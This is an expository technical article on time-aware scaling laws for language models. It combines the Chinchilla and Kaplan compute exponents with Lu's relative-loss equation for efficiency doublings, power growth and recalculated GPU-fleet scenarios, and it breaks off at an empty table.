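# Time-aware scaling laws: combining cumulative compute, efficiency gains and calendar time

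## Static scaling laws and what counts as efficiency

A scaling law for language models is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked out the standard forms in 2020 and 2022, and developers have since used them to choose model size and the amount of training text. These formulas relate error to total computation and contain no dates, so forecasting how good models will be in a given year also requires an account of how fast computation becomes available. Several papers provide one by assuming that the efficiency of chips, software or training methods keeps doubling at some rate. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) makes the most explicit proposal of this kind. The reliability of these forecasts depends mostly on whether the efficiency gains persist, and judging that requires first defining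 "efficiency".

### Loss and compute

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually follows, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, a probability of one in ten gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero. Training loss is the average over many tokens, so a loss of 1.9 nats per token corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 15% for the correct token. Loss also depends on how the text is split into tokens, which makes losses from different systems hard to compare.

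Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual estimate. Each of the model's N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, which comes to 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. That makes 6N operations per token, and for D tokens

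C ≈ 6·N·D.

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

### From two variables to one

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

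E is the irreducible loss. Even an ideal model cannot predict a writer's next word with certainty, so some loss remains however large the model is. In practice, E is estimated as the intercept of a fitted curve, and nobody has measured it directly. A/N^α is the added loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the added loss from training it on a finite amount of text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

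Suppose now that a developer has a fixed budget C. Choosing N also fixes D, because D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β.

A larger model shrinks the first penalty and, by leaving fewer tokens for the same money, raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best compromise:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

Solving for N and D, one finds that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). Put these back into the two penalties and both turn out to fall with the same power of compute, so they merge into a single term:

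L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α+β).

K combines the constants, L − E is the excess loss, and κ is the scaling exponent. With the published values, κ = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 ≈ 0.154. The formula holds only for runs that split compute optimally between model size and data; any other split gives a higher loss for the same compute.

The published exponents are rounded rather coarsely. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports more precise values from the source files of Hoffmann's paper (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), which give a κ of 0.155 and a K of about 1,075. The table uses these values. Its last column gives the percentage fall in total loss for each 1% of extra compute, written as an exponent.

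| Training compute (operations) | Excess loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Local exponent of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.75 | 3.45 | 0.079 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.86 | 2.55 | 0.052 |
| 10²² | 0.42 | 2.11 | 0.031 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.017 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the excess loss, while the total loss falls by less each time. Hoffmann's fixed-budget runs ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, so every row except the second is an extrapolation.

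Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the law again. They got α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 and a floor of 1.82, which implies κ of about 0.178. Hoffmann's optimiser had stopped too early in the original fit. The original parameters implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The new parameters imply about 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the result on balancing model size and data as reproduced and robust.

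*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula describes its own data well but predicts held-out models less accurately the further their compute is from that of the fitted models. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the two-penalty form also often fits significantly worse than alternatives and lacks theoretical support. It seems safest to treat κ as a summary of the experiments it was fitted to, uncertain by at least the difference between 0.154 and 0.178.

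### Why some papers report 0.05

Kaplan and colleagues had reported a much smaller exponent two years earlier. They fitted total loss as a power law in compute with no floor and obtained 0.050 (0.057 before they corrected for inefficient batch sizes). They saw no flattening within the range they tested, but noted that the trend must eventually level off because natural language has non-zero entropy.

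Most of the gap between 0.05 and 0.154 comes from leaving out the floor. If a floor exists, extra compute reduces only the part of the loss above it, so the local exponent of total loss is κ·(L − E)/L, where (L − E)/L is the share of the loss above the floor. At 10²⁰ operations that share is about a third, and a third of 0.155 is 0.052. A straight line fitted to losses around that scale will have a slope near 0.05 even if Hoffmann's law is exactly right.

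Other data sets give similar results. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collected exponents from the literature and found values close to 0.05 in nearly all studies that omit the floor. A pure power law fitted to Hoffmann's own data also gives about 0.05. For the loss curve that OpenAI published for GPT-4, the paper reports an exponent of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. In the paper's own training runs, the exponent moved from 0.048 to 0.074 depending only on how high a floor the fit allowed, so data of this kind do not determine the exponent and the floor separately.

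*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) identified two further causes. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into vectors, out of their counts, and they studied small models, where these parameters are a large share of the total. Pearce and Song generated artificial losses from Hoffmann's law for 20 model sizes in Kaplan's range, counted compute in Kaplan's way and fitted Kaplan's formula. They recovered exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from Kaplan's 0.057.

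The two exponents therefore describe different quantities. With an exponent of 0.05 on total loss, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses this figure to argue that returns to scale are extremely poor. With an exponent of 0.154 on excess loss, halving the excess takes about 90 times the compute. Using 0.05 in the excess-loss formula would overstate that requirement more than ten-thousandfold. If the floor is 1.69, however, no amount of compute can halve a total loss already below 3.38, so the million-fold figure does not apply there.

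### A price without a date

Neither version of the law includes time. Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model whose budget Hoffmann and colleagues took as their reference, used 5.76 × 10²³ operations. That would take a week on a cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ operations a second and almost two years on one that sustains 10¹⁶. The predicted loss is the same in both cases, about 1.92 nats if the split between parameters and tokens is optimal. Ten times the compute lowers it to 1.85. The law thus gives the compute needed for an improvement, but not when anyone will have that much compute.

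GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of their predecessor, by Forethought's figures. With κ = 0.154, a 70-fold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by nearly half, whether the generations are two years apart or twenty. Lu (2026) points out in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that the classical law takes compute as given and leaves out how long it takes to supply and how much power it needs. Lu's dynamic version accounts for these by including an efficiency that grows over time.

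### Four kinds of efficiency

The word "efficiency" covers at least four different ratios in this literature, and they need not move together.

Operations per joule depends on the hardware and how well software uses it. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second while drawing one kilowatt performs 10¹² operations per joule, and a run of Gopher's size would consume 160 megawatt-hours on such chips. Operations can be counted in two ways. Physical compute is the number of operations the chips carry out. Lu instead counts logical compute, the number of operations that a dense, uniform-precision version of the model would need, so a shortcut such as activating only part of the network raises efficiency by Lu's measure even on an unchanged chip.

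Operations per dollar also depends on the prices of chips, buildings, electricity and capital. If an hour on the imaginary chip costs two dollars, the run costs $320,000. If a glut of chips halved the hourly rate, operations per dollar would double but operations per joule would not change.

The compute needed to reach a given performance depends on the training method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and found that it had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. This factor is called a compute-equivalent gain, and multiplying physical compute by it gives effective compute relative to the older method. The measured gain depends on the baseline, and would have been 30 if AlexNet's creators had stopped training after 62 passes through the data. A gain that is equally large at every scale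 lowers K in the compute-only law but does not change κ. This is why Forethought objects that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for progress without improving how progress scales with compute.

Price per token at use is what a customer pays to run a finished model, and it can fall while training becomes more expensive. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is optimal for its size. Its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, more than Chinchilla's. But it needs about 16 billion operations to process a token, against Chinchilla's 140 billion. Its developers used more compute in training to save compute on every later use. Market prices also include profit margins, so a price cut may reflect competition rather than technical change.

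### Doublings per year

To enter a model of progress over time, any of these improvements has to become a rate. If a ratio improves by a factor R over a given number of years, the efficiency-doubling rate is

γ = log₂(R)/years.

For AlexNet, the 2020 study put the doubling time at 16 months, or 4/3 of a year, so γ = 0.75. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Forethought, estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for language models to about a third each year, which gives γ = log₂(3) ≈ 1.58. Given γ, the annual improvement factor is 2^γ and the doubling time in months is 12/γ. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling in transistor counts every two years, corresponds to γ = 0.5.

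Doublings are convenient because they can be added, while growth factors have to be multiplied. Epoch AI also estimated that the physical compute used in training grew fourfold a year, which is two doublings. Adding the 1.58 doublings from algorithms gives 3.58 doublings of effective compute a year, or a factor of 12. Only the 1.58 is certainly an efficiency gain, because a developer can quadruple physical compute by buying more chips.

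Expressing different quantities in the same unit makes them easy to confuse. Lu cites the AI Index 2025, which found that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. That converts to γ of about 4.1, more than five times the AlexNet rate, and Lu rightly warns against comparing the two directly. Adding them would be worse, because the price per token already reflects any gains from cheaper hardware and better methods.

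## Loss as a function of time: Lu's relative-loss equation

Lu turns the static power law into a forecast by calculating how much compute a developer with a fixed power supply will have accumulated after t years if the number of operations per joule rises every year. Substituting that amount for the fixed compute budget in the law gives loss as a function of calendar time. Lu published the equation in a 2025 preprint and restated it in a 2026 one, both as sole author. Neither preprint tests it against data from real models, and Lu wrote in the first that such validation was still needed. However, the derivation is short, and each of its assumptions is easy to vary.

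### From efficiency to accumulated compute

Let ε(t) be the number of operations that a developer gets from one joule at time t, counted in years from the starting date. (Lu uses a script E, which looks too much like E, the irreducible loss.) If efficiency doubles γ times a year, then

ε(t) = ε₀·2^(γt),

where ε₀ is the efficiency at the start.

Suppose now that the developer draws a constant power P₀. In a short interval ds around time s, the machines consume the energy P₀·ds and perform ε(s)·P₀·ds operations. Adding up these contributions gives the compute added between the start and time t:

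ΔC(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ε₀·2^(γs)·P₀ ds = ε₀·P₀·(2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2).

The factor ln 2, about 0.693, appears because the integral of 2^(γs) is 2^(γs)/(γ ln 2).

The developer also has an initial stock of compute. Lu sets it equal to what the power supply yields in one year at the initial efficiency:

C₀ = ε₀·P₀ × 1 year.

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second on one kilowatt draw 10 megawatts, for example, and their C₀ is about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Cumulative compute, as a multiple of this stock, is then

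C(t)/C₀ = 1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2),

with t in years. If loss is proportional to C^(−κ), dividing the loss at time t by the loss at the start removes the constant of proportionality. What remains is the relative-loss equation:

R(t) = L(t)/L(0) = [1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2)]^(−κ).

The power supply and the initial efficiency also drop out, so only γ and κ determine the shape of the curve. A developer with ten times the power has a lower loss at every date, but its loss falls in the same proportion.

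### With and without efficiency gains

At γ = 0 the fraction in the equation becomes 0/0, so this case needs a limit. For small γ, 2^(γt) is close to 1 + γt·ln 2, and the fraction approaches t. The equation becomes

R(t) = (1 + t)^(−κ).

This is the static law for a machine that runs indefinitely without improving. It adds C₀ to the cumulative compute each year, so the loss falls by less each year than it did the year before.

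When t is large and γ is positive, the term 2^(γt) dominates everything else in the bracket, and

R(t) ≈ (γ ln 2)^κ·2^(−κγt).

Each year now multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−κγ). With κ = 0.048, the exponent in Lu's 2025 examples, and γ = 2, that factor is 0.936, so the loss falls by about 6% a year. Efficiency growth thus turns a flattening power law in time into an exponential decline at a constant percentage rate. The table shows the effect over ten years at κ = 0.048.

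| γ (doublings a year) | Compute after ten years (multiples of C₀) | Loss after ten years (share of starting loss) | Fall during first year | Fall during tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.89 | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.75 | 347 | 0.76 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 756,000 | 0.52 | 5.4% | 6.4% |

The first-year figures are much closer together than the tenth-year ones. At the start, the loss falls at a rate of κ a year whatever γ is, because the machines add compute at a rate of one C₀ a year and efficiency has not yet begun to grow. Progress then speeds up if γ is above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, and slows down if γ is below it.

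This early behaviour comes from Lu's choice of a one-year stock. A developer whose efficiency had always doubled at the rate γ, on constant power, would already have accumulated 1/(γ ln 2) years' worth of compute by the starting date, or 2.9 years' worth at γ = 0.5 and 0.7 at γ = 2. If that stock replaces C₀, the bracket reduces to 2^(γt) and the loss declines exponentially from the first day. The one-year stock is therefore a convention that affects the first few years of Lu's curve but not its long-run rate of decline.

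A more serious difficulty is that the 2025 version applies the equation to total loss and has no floor, so the predicted loss declines exponentially towards zero and passes below any positive floor. This can happen within a few years. Hoffmann's law predicts a loss of roughly 1.90 nats for 10²⁴ operations. Starting from that loss, with κ = 0.048, the predicted loss falls below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 in about two years if γ = 2, and in a little over four if γ = 0.5.

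### The 2026 restatement

In the 2026 paper Lu removes this problem by applying the same bracket to excess loss:

X(t) = (L(t) − E)/(L(0) − E) = [1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2)]^(−κ).

Total loss is then E + (L(0) − E)·X(t), which approaches the floor but never crosses it. This change also makes the improvements look smaller. For the model at 1.90 nats, halving the excess loss lowers total loss to about 1.80 and raises the typical probability of the correct token from 15% to about 16.5%. If excess loss falls by a constant percentage each year, the annual gain in nats also shrinks over time.

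In a second correction, Lu changes the formula for κ from α/(α + β), given in the 2025 paper, to αβ/(α + β). The old formula is the exponent that describes how the optimal number of training tokens grows with compute. With Hoffmann's values it gives 0.55, more than ten times the 0.048 in Lu's examples, so the examples cannot have used it.

The restated version also breaks efficiency into four factors that multiply together. Silicon efficiency is the energy performance of chips and memory. Numerical efficiency comes from storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits, and architectural efficiency from designs that activate only part of a network for each token. Systems efficiency covers software, communication between chips and the share of time the chips spend working. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the doubling rates of the four factors add up to γ. For example, if silicon contributes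 0.5 doublings a year, the other three must together contribute 0.25 for γ to reach 0.75. Lu calls the split heuristic because the factors interact strongly, so a rate measured for one factor in isolation may not hold when all four are combined.

Engineers already report a related figure, model FLOPs utilisation. It divides the rate at which a system performs the operations the model requires by the chip's advertised peak rate. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second against an advertised peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ has a utilisation of 50%. If the manufacturer instead advertises a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ for a coarser number format, utilisation for the same work falls to 25%, though the chip performs as many operations per joule as before. Lu prefers to divide by energy for this reason. The numerator is still logical compute, which has its own problems of definition.

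The paper's main claim is that continued scaling requires repeated efficiency doublings. The argument starts from the energy needed to reach a target loss, which is the required compute divided by efficiency:

energy ∝ (L − E)^(−1/κ)/ε.

Halving the excess loss multiplies the required compute by 2^(1/κ). To do this with the same energy, a developer needs 1/κ doublings of efficiency, which is about 16 at κ = 0.063 and 6.5 at κ = 0.154. Without them, energy use has to grow by the same factor as compute. Lu compares the situation to Moore's Law, interpreted as a shared expectation that guided the chip industry's investment, but concedes that AI has no such agreed rate. The equation takes γ as an input, so it cannot show that the doublings will happen. They also may not be strictly required, since Lu accepts that larger clusters and power budgets can supply part of the growth in compute.

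### How much depends on κ

Lu sets κ to 0.063 for the curves in the 2026 paper, without giving a source. This value is close to the exponents for total loss without a floor, but the restated equation describes excess loss, for which fitted exponents are higher.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give one such value in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a standard collection of web text. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, which gave an exponent of 0.093. They report that Porian and colleagues found 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokeniser and slightly different data, and that Hoffmann's 0.154 used a different tokeniser and different text. The statistical margin on Gundlach and colleagues' fits is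 at most 0.001, but they expect larger errors from training settings, the choice of floor and the data. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so applying 0.093 to current systems is a long extrapolation.

A theoretical argument gives a value slightly above Hoffmann's. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) trace excess loss to three sources. The part due to incomplete training falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the amount of training. They attribute this to softmax, the function that converts a network's outputs into probabilities, which slows learning as the predicted distributions become sharply peaked. A second part falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, because the network must represent more features than its internal vectors have dimensions. The third falls in inverse proportion to depth, because successive layers do similar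 work and average out one another's errors.

The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. If both dimensions grow together, each grows as N^(1/3), and the penalty for finite size therefore falls as N^(−1/3). The data penalty falls as D^(−1/3). Setting α = β = 1/3 gives

κ = (1/3 × 1/3)/(2/3) = 1/6 ≈ 0.167.

Liu and Gore found this consistent with the reconstructed Hoffmann data and with a separate family of models called Farseer. In these fits they fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients, so the agreement shows that 1/6 is compatible with the data but doesn't rule out nearby values. They present the idea as a hypothesis that still needs verification.

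The next table gives the time needed to halve excess loss under each exponent. Setting X(t) = 1/2 and solving for t gives

t = log₂[1 + γ ln 2·(2^(1/κ) − 1)]/γ.

| κ | Source of the exponent | Compute needed (multiples of C₀) | Years at γ = 0 | Years at γ = 0.75 | Years at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | Lu | 60,000 | 60,000 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.093 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1,700 | 1,700 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
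| 0.154 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 90 | 89 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.167 | Liu and Gore | 64 | 63 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

At γ = 0.75, the rate measured for AlexNet-level image recognition, the time required is 20 years with Lu's exponent, 13 with that of Gundlach and colleagues and 7 with Hoffmann's. The compute requirements differ by a factor of more than 900, but the times differ much less because, with steady doubling, a thousandfold larger requirement adds only ten doublings.

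The disagreement over κ still matters as much as any plausible disagreement over γ. Over long periods the two enter the equation only as the product κγ, so underestimating κ has the same effect as underestimating the pace of efficiency gains. With κ = 0.154 and γ = 0.75, the excess loss halves in 7.4 years. With κ = 0.063, halving it in the same time would require a γ of about 2.2. Over ten years, the excess loss falls to 69% of its starting value with κ = 0.063 and γ = 0.75, and also with κ = 0.154 and no efficiency gains at all. Under the lower exponent, most of that decline comes from efficiency doublings, whereas under the higher one, ten more years of computing on unchanged machines is enough to produce it.

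Lu also treats κ as fixed while efficiency improves. The 2025 paper argues that sparsity and coarser number formats don't change it. If Liu and Gore are right, this holds fairly broadly, because changes to data and architecture within the current class of models affect the coefficients but not the exponents. But Gundlach and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs, the standard networks before the Transformer, and 0.093 for modern Transformers trained on the same text. At γ = 0.75, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would by itself shorten the halving time from almost 19 years to 13. Lu's model can't represent this effect because it assumes that better methods change only γ.

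Lu's first paper describes the optimal split between model size and data as a best case. This split also requires the amount of text to grow roughly with the square root of compute. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A 90-fold increase in compute would require 13 to 17 trillion, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, and a 60,000-fold increase would require more than 300 trillion. The equation has no term for the supply of text, so when κ is low it also assumes very large amounts of data.

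### If power is not constant

Developers have been adding machines as well as improving them, so constant power is a poor description of recent years. The equation is easy to extend. Let power grow by π doublings a year (π is a rate here and has nothing to do with circles), so that P(t) = P₀·2^(πt). The compute added by time t is

ΔC(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ε₀·2^(γs)·P₀·2^(πs) ds = ε₀·P₀·(2^((γ+π)t) − 1)/((γ + π) ln 2).

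This is the old expression with γ + π in place of γ, and the same substitution works in the loss equation:

X(t) = [1 + (2^((γ+π)t) − 1)/((γ + π) ln 2)]^(−κ).

If efficiency doubles 0.75 times a year, also doubling power once a year cuts the time needed to halve excess loss from 7.4 years to 3.9 with κ = 0.154, and from 20 years to 9 with κ = 0.063. By the time the loss has halved, a 10-megawatt cluster has grown to about 150 megawatts in the first case and about 6 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations, in the second. A doubling of power has the same effect on the loss curve as a doubling of efficiency, but it also raises the electricity bill.

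For the same reason, an analyst can estimate at most the sum γ + π from a record of falling losses. An analyst who assumes constant power and fits Lu's original equation to such a record will attribute the effect of larger clusters to efficiency. Separating the two requires measuring power directly.

The two rates must also refer to matching quantities. If π is the growth of electrical power, γ must include gains in operations per joule. If an analyst instead uses the growth of physical compute, that figure already includes the effect of more efficient chips. γ must then include only gains that reduce the physical operations needed for a given result, because including the chips' gains would count them twice.

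Lu's 2025 paper defends constant power in another way, by treating a constant average as an upper bound on what a varying supply could deliver. That is wrong whenever efficiency is growing, because energy spent later buys more operations. Take γ = 2 and a period of two years. Constant power P₀ yields (2⁴ − 1)/(2 ln 2), or 10.8 times C₀. A developer who leaves the machines off in the first year and runs them at 2P₀ in the second uses the same energy and has the same average power. The yield is

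2 × (2⁴ − 2²)/(2 ln 2) = 17.3 times C₀,

which is 60% more. For any γ the ratio of the late schedule to the constant one is 2·2^γ/(2^γ + 1). The advantage is 17% at γ = 0.5 and 25% at γ = 0.75, and it disappears only at γ = 0. Spending all the energy in the first year has the opposite effect and at γ = 2 delivers just 40% of the constant schedule's compute.

In general, the compute added over a period equals the period's length multiplied by the sum of two terms: average power times average efficiency, and the covariance between power and efficiency. The covariance is positive when both rise together, as they do when developers build larger clusters from better chips, so assuming constant power at its average level underestimates the compute added. The claim would hold if P₀ instead stood for the highest power available at any time, since no schedule can add more compute than running at that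 maximum throughout. Lu's 2026 paper assumes approximately constant power and does not repeat the claim.

### Adding up compute across projects

Hoffmann's law predicts the loss of one training run from the compute of that run. Lu's C(t) instead includes the initial stock of compute and every operation since the starting date. Lu's 2025 paper argues that each phase of progress draws on all earlier investment in compute. This is partly true, since developers sometimes continue training an existing model or convert it into a larger one, and older models can write or filter text for newer ones. But developers usually train a new model from random parameters, and the operations used to train its predecessor do not count towards its loss.

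The resulting error depends on how much of the total is recent. Once the initial stock has become negligible, the last year supplies a share of all accumulated compute equal to

1 − 2^(−γ).

At γ = 2 this is 75%, so a developer who trains a new model for one year on all the available machines uses three quarters of the compute that Lu's equation assumes. With κ = 0.154 the excess loss is 4.5% higher than the equation predicts, and with κ = 0.063 it is 1.8% higher. Since compute doubles every six months at this rate, the new model lags the predicted curve by about two and a half months.

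Slower growth makes the correction larger. At γ = 0.75, the last year's share is 41% and the lag is 1.7 years. At γ = 0.5, the share is 29% and the lag is 3.5 years. The doubling rate again depends on the sum γ + π, so growing power reduces the error. With γ = 0.75 and power doubling every year, the share is 70% and the lag is between three and four months. In each case the share stays the same from year to year, so the correction shifts the curve without changing its long-run slope.

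A more consistent comparison sets one year's run against another year's run. If the starting model also used one year's compute on the same trend, the share appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves

X(t) = 2^(−κγt).

The excess loss then halves every 1/(κγ) years. At γ = 0.75 that is 21.2 years for κ = 0.063, 14.3 for κ = 0.093 and 8.7 for κ = 0.154, each about 1.3 years longer than Lu's version gives. The simpler formula also holds if the developer spends only part of each year's compute on the main run and the rest on experiments or on serving customers, as long as the proportion stays constant. The choice between the two formulas has little effect on the halving time compared with the uncertainty in κ.

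The exception is γ = 0 with constant power. Successive one-year runs then use the same compute, so under the static law the loss does not fall. The curve (1 + t)^(−κ) applies only if the developer continues a single run for the whole period, so the thousands of years in Lu's 2025 example without efficiency gains would have to be one uninterrupted training run.

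## Lu's examples recalculated: GPU fleets, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3

Lu's 2025 paper applies the relative-loss equation to five hypothetical developers, all trying to lower their training loss to 0.68 nats per token. It then compares two real models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 405B, to show how much efficiency can differ between developers. Most of the arithmetic for the five developers is right, but the target is below the irreducible loss that other researchers have fitted. The result for the real models depends mainly on which parameters one counts.

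### Five ways to reach the same loss

The reference developer trains a model for one year on 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for most AI training, and ends the year with a loss of 1.0. Lu sets κ to 0.048. Lowering the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 then requires cumulative compute to grow by a factor of

0.68^(−1/0.048) ≈ 3,086.

If efficiency never improves, the developer can either run the same machines for another 3,085 years or buy 309 million GPUs and finish in one year. Lu rounds these figures to 3,000 years and 300 million GPUs, and calls the two cases "Unfold in Time" and "Unfold in Space". Microsoft Azure's model card *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists Nvidia's H100 chip at 700 watts. At that rating, 309 million chips would draw about 216 gigawatts, not counting cooling.

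Efficiency improves in the other three scenarios. Baseline keeps the 100,000 GPUs and doubles efficiency every two years. Turtle has 10,000 GPUs but doubles efficiency three times a year, and Hare has 150,000 and doubles it twice a year. Fleet size also affects the loss at the end of the first year, which Lu calculates by multiplying the reference loss by (fleet/100,000)^(−κ).

| Scenario | GPUs | γ | Starting loss, Lu | Starting loss, recalculated | Years to 0.68, Lu | Years to 0.68, recalculated |
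|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfold in Space | 300 million | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfold in Time | 100,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3,000 | 3,085 |
| Baseline | 100,000 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 20.1 |
| Turtle | 10,000 | 3 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Hare | 150,000 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 5 | 5.7 |

Only Hare's starting loss is wrong. It is printed as 0.95, but having 1.5 times as many GPUs lowers the loss only to 1.5^(−0.048), or 0.98. Reaching 0.95 would take about 291,000 GPUs, nearly twice Hare's fleet. With the corrected value, Hare needs nearly six months longer than the printed value implies and finishes after Turtle.

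Lu also describes Turtle's rate as "tripling annually", but three doublings a year multiply efficiency by eight. If efficiency really tripled each year, γ would be 1.58 and Turtle would need 9.5 years. The times in the table also have different starting points. Unfold in Space reaches the target during its first year of training, but the times for the other four are counted from the end of their first year. If the count starts when the machines are switched on, Baseline takes 21.1 years, Turtle 6.3 and Hare 6.7.

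Turtle's short time depends on its efficiency rising about 64,000-fold in 5.3 years, which is a very demanding assumption. For comparison, Lu cites an Nvidia figure of a 45,000-fold gain over eight years in the energy efficiency of generating tokens, which is a γ of about 1.9. Even with three efficiency doublings a year, Turtle's loss stays above Hare's for about the first four and a half years. With 2.5 doublings a year, Turtle would need 6.3 years and finish after Hare.

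### What a larger fleet buys

The scenarios vary both the size of the fleet and the doubling rate. To separate the two effects, suppose a developer has r times the reference fleet from the start and must accumulate F times the reference stock of compute. The target date then satisfies

r·[1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2)] = F,

which gives

t = log₂[1 + γ ln 2·(F/r − 1)]/γ.

When F/r is large, the two ones hardly matter and

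t ≈ [log₂(γ ln 2·F) − log₂ r]/γ.

A fleet r times larger therefore saves about log₂(r)/γ years. It supplies log₂ r doublings at once, while the smaller fleet has to wait for efficiency gains to provide them. A fleet ten times larger supplies 3.3 doublings, which saves 6.6 years at γ = 0.5, 1.7 years at γ = 2 and 1.1 years at γ = 3.

Hare's extra 50,000 GPUs equal only 0.58 of a doubling. They shorten the time to the target by about three and a half months, from 6.0 years to 5.7, and raise the electricity bill by half for the whole period. Increasing the doubling rate, γ, has a much larger effect. With 100,000 GPUs, raising γ from 0.5 to 2 cuts the time from 20.1 years to 6.0. A developer who stayed at γ = 0.5 would need about 16 million GPUs to finish as early as Hare.

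The same reasoning corrects one of Lu's sensitivity tests. Lu doubles the initial stock of compute while leaving the yearly supply unchanged, so the same percentage fall in loss requires twice as much new compute. At γ = 2, the full formula adds half a year, raising the total from 5.06 years to 5.56. Lu gets 5.78 years by extending the slope at the starting point in a straight line across the whole doubling.

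### A target below the floor

All of these times rest on the assumption that a loss of 0.68 is possible. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats per token, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained 1.82 from the reconstructed data, and Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 in their experiments. With any of these values, no amount of compute or efficiency lowers the loss to 0.68, or even to the reference developer's starting loss of 1.0.

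Hoffmann's law gives a very different result for the same developer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on Llama 3, reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the 405-billion-parameter model, and the model card lists 30.84 million GPU hours, which works out to about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each GPU. At this speed, 100,000 GPUs perform roughly 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. For that budget, the law predicts a loss of 1.76 nats, of which only 0.07 is excess loss. The exact value is uncertain because the budget is far outside the range of Hoffmann's experiments, but the formula could not bring it near 1.0.

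A different tokeniser could lower the floor. The total loss over a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so splitting the same text into twice as many tokens would halve the average, taking a floor of 1.69 to about 0.85. Reaching 0.68 would take about two and a half times as many tokens. Very predictable text, such as repetitive code, would also have a lower floor. The fitted floors therefore rule out a loss of 0.68 only for data and tokenisers like those used to fit these scaling laws.

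Lu interprets the target as a model that predicts the next token correctly about half the time, which confuses loss with accuracy. A loss of 0.68 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 51%. A model that assigns 99% to the correct token at half of all positions and 2% at the other half has a top guess that is right about half the time, but its loss is 1.96 nats. A developer can therefore aim for 50% accuracy without aiming for a loss below the floor.

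### The scenarios as a reduction in excess loss

Lu applies the equation to excess loss in the 2026 paper but does not rework the five scenarios. The natural repair is to change the target from 0.68 nats to 68% of the reference developer's excess loss. If κ stays at 0.048, the times in the first table do not change, because the equation depends only on that ratio. But exponents fitted to excess loss are larger than 0.048, which greatly reduces the compute required.

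| | κ = 0.048 | κ = 0.063 | κ = 0.093 | κ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
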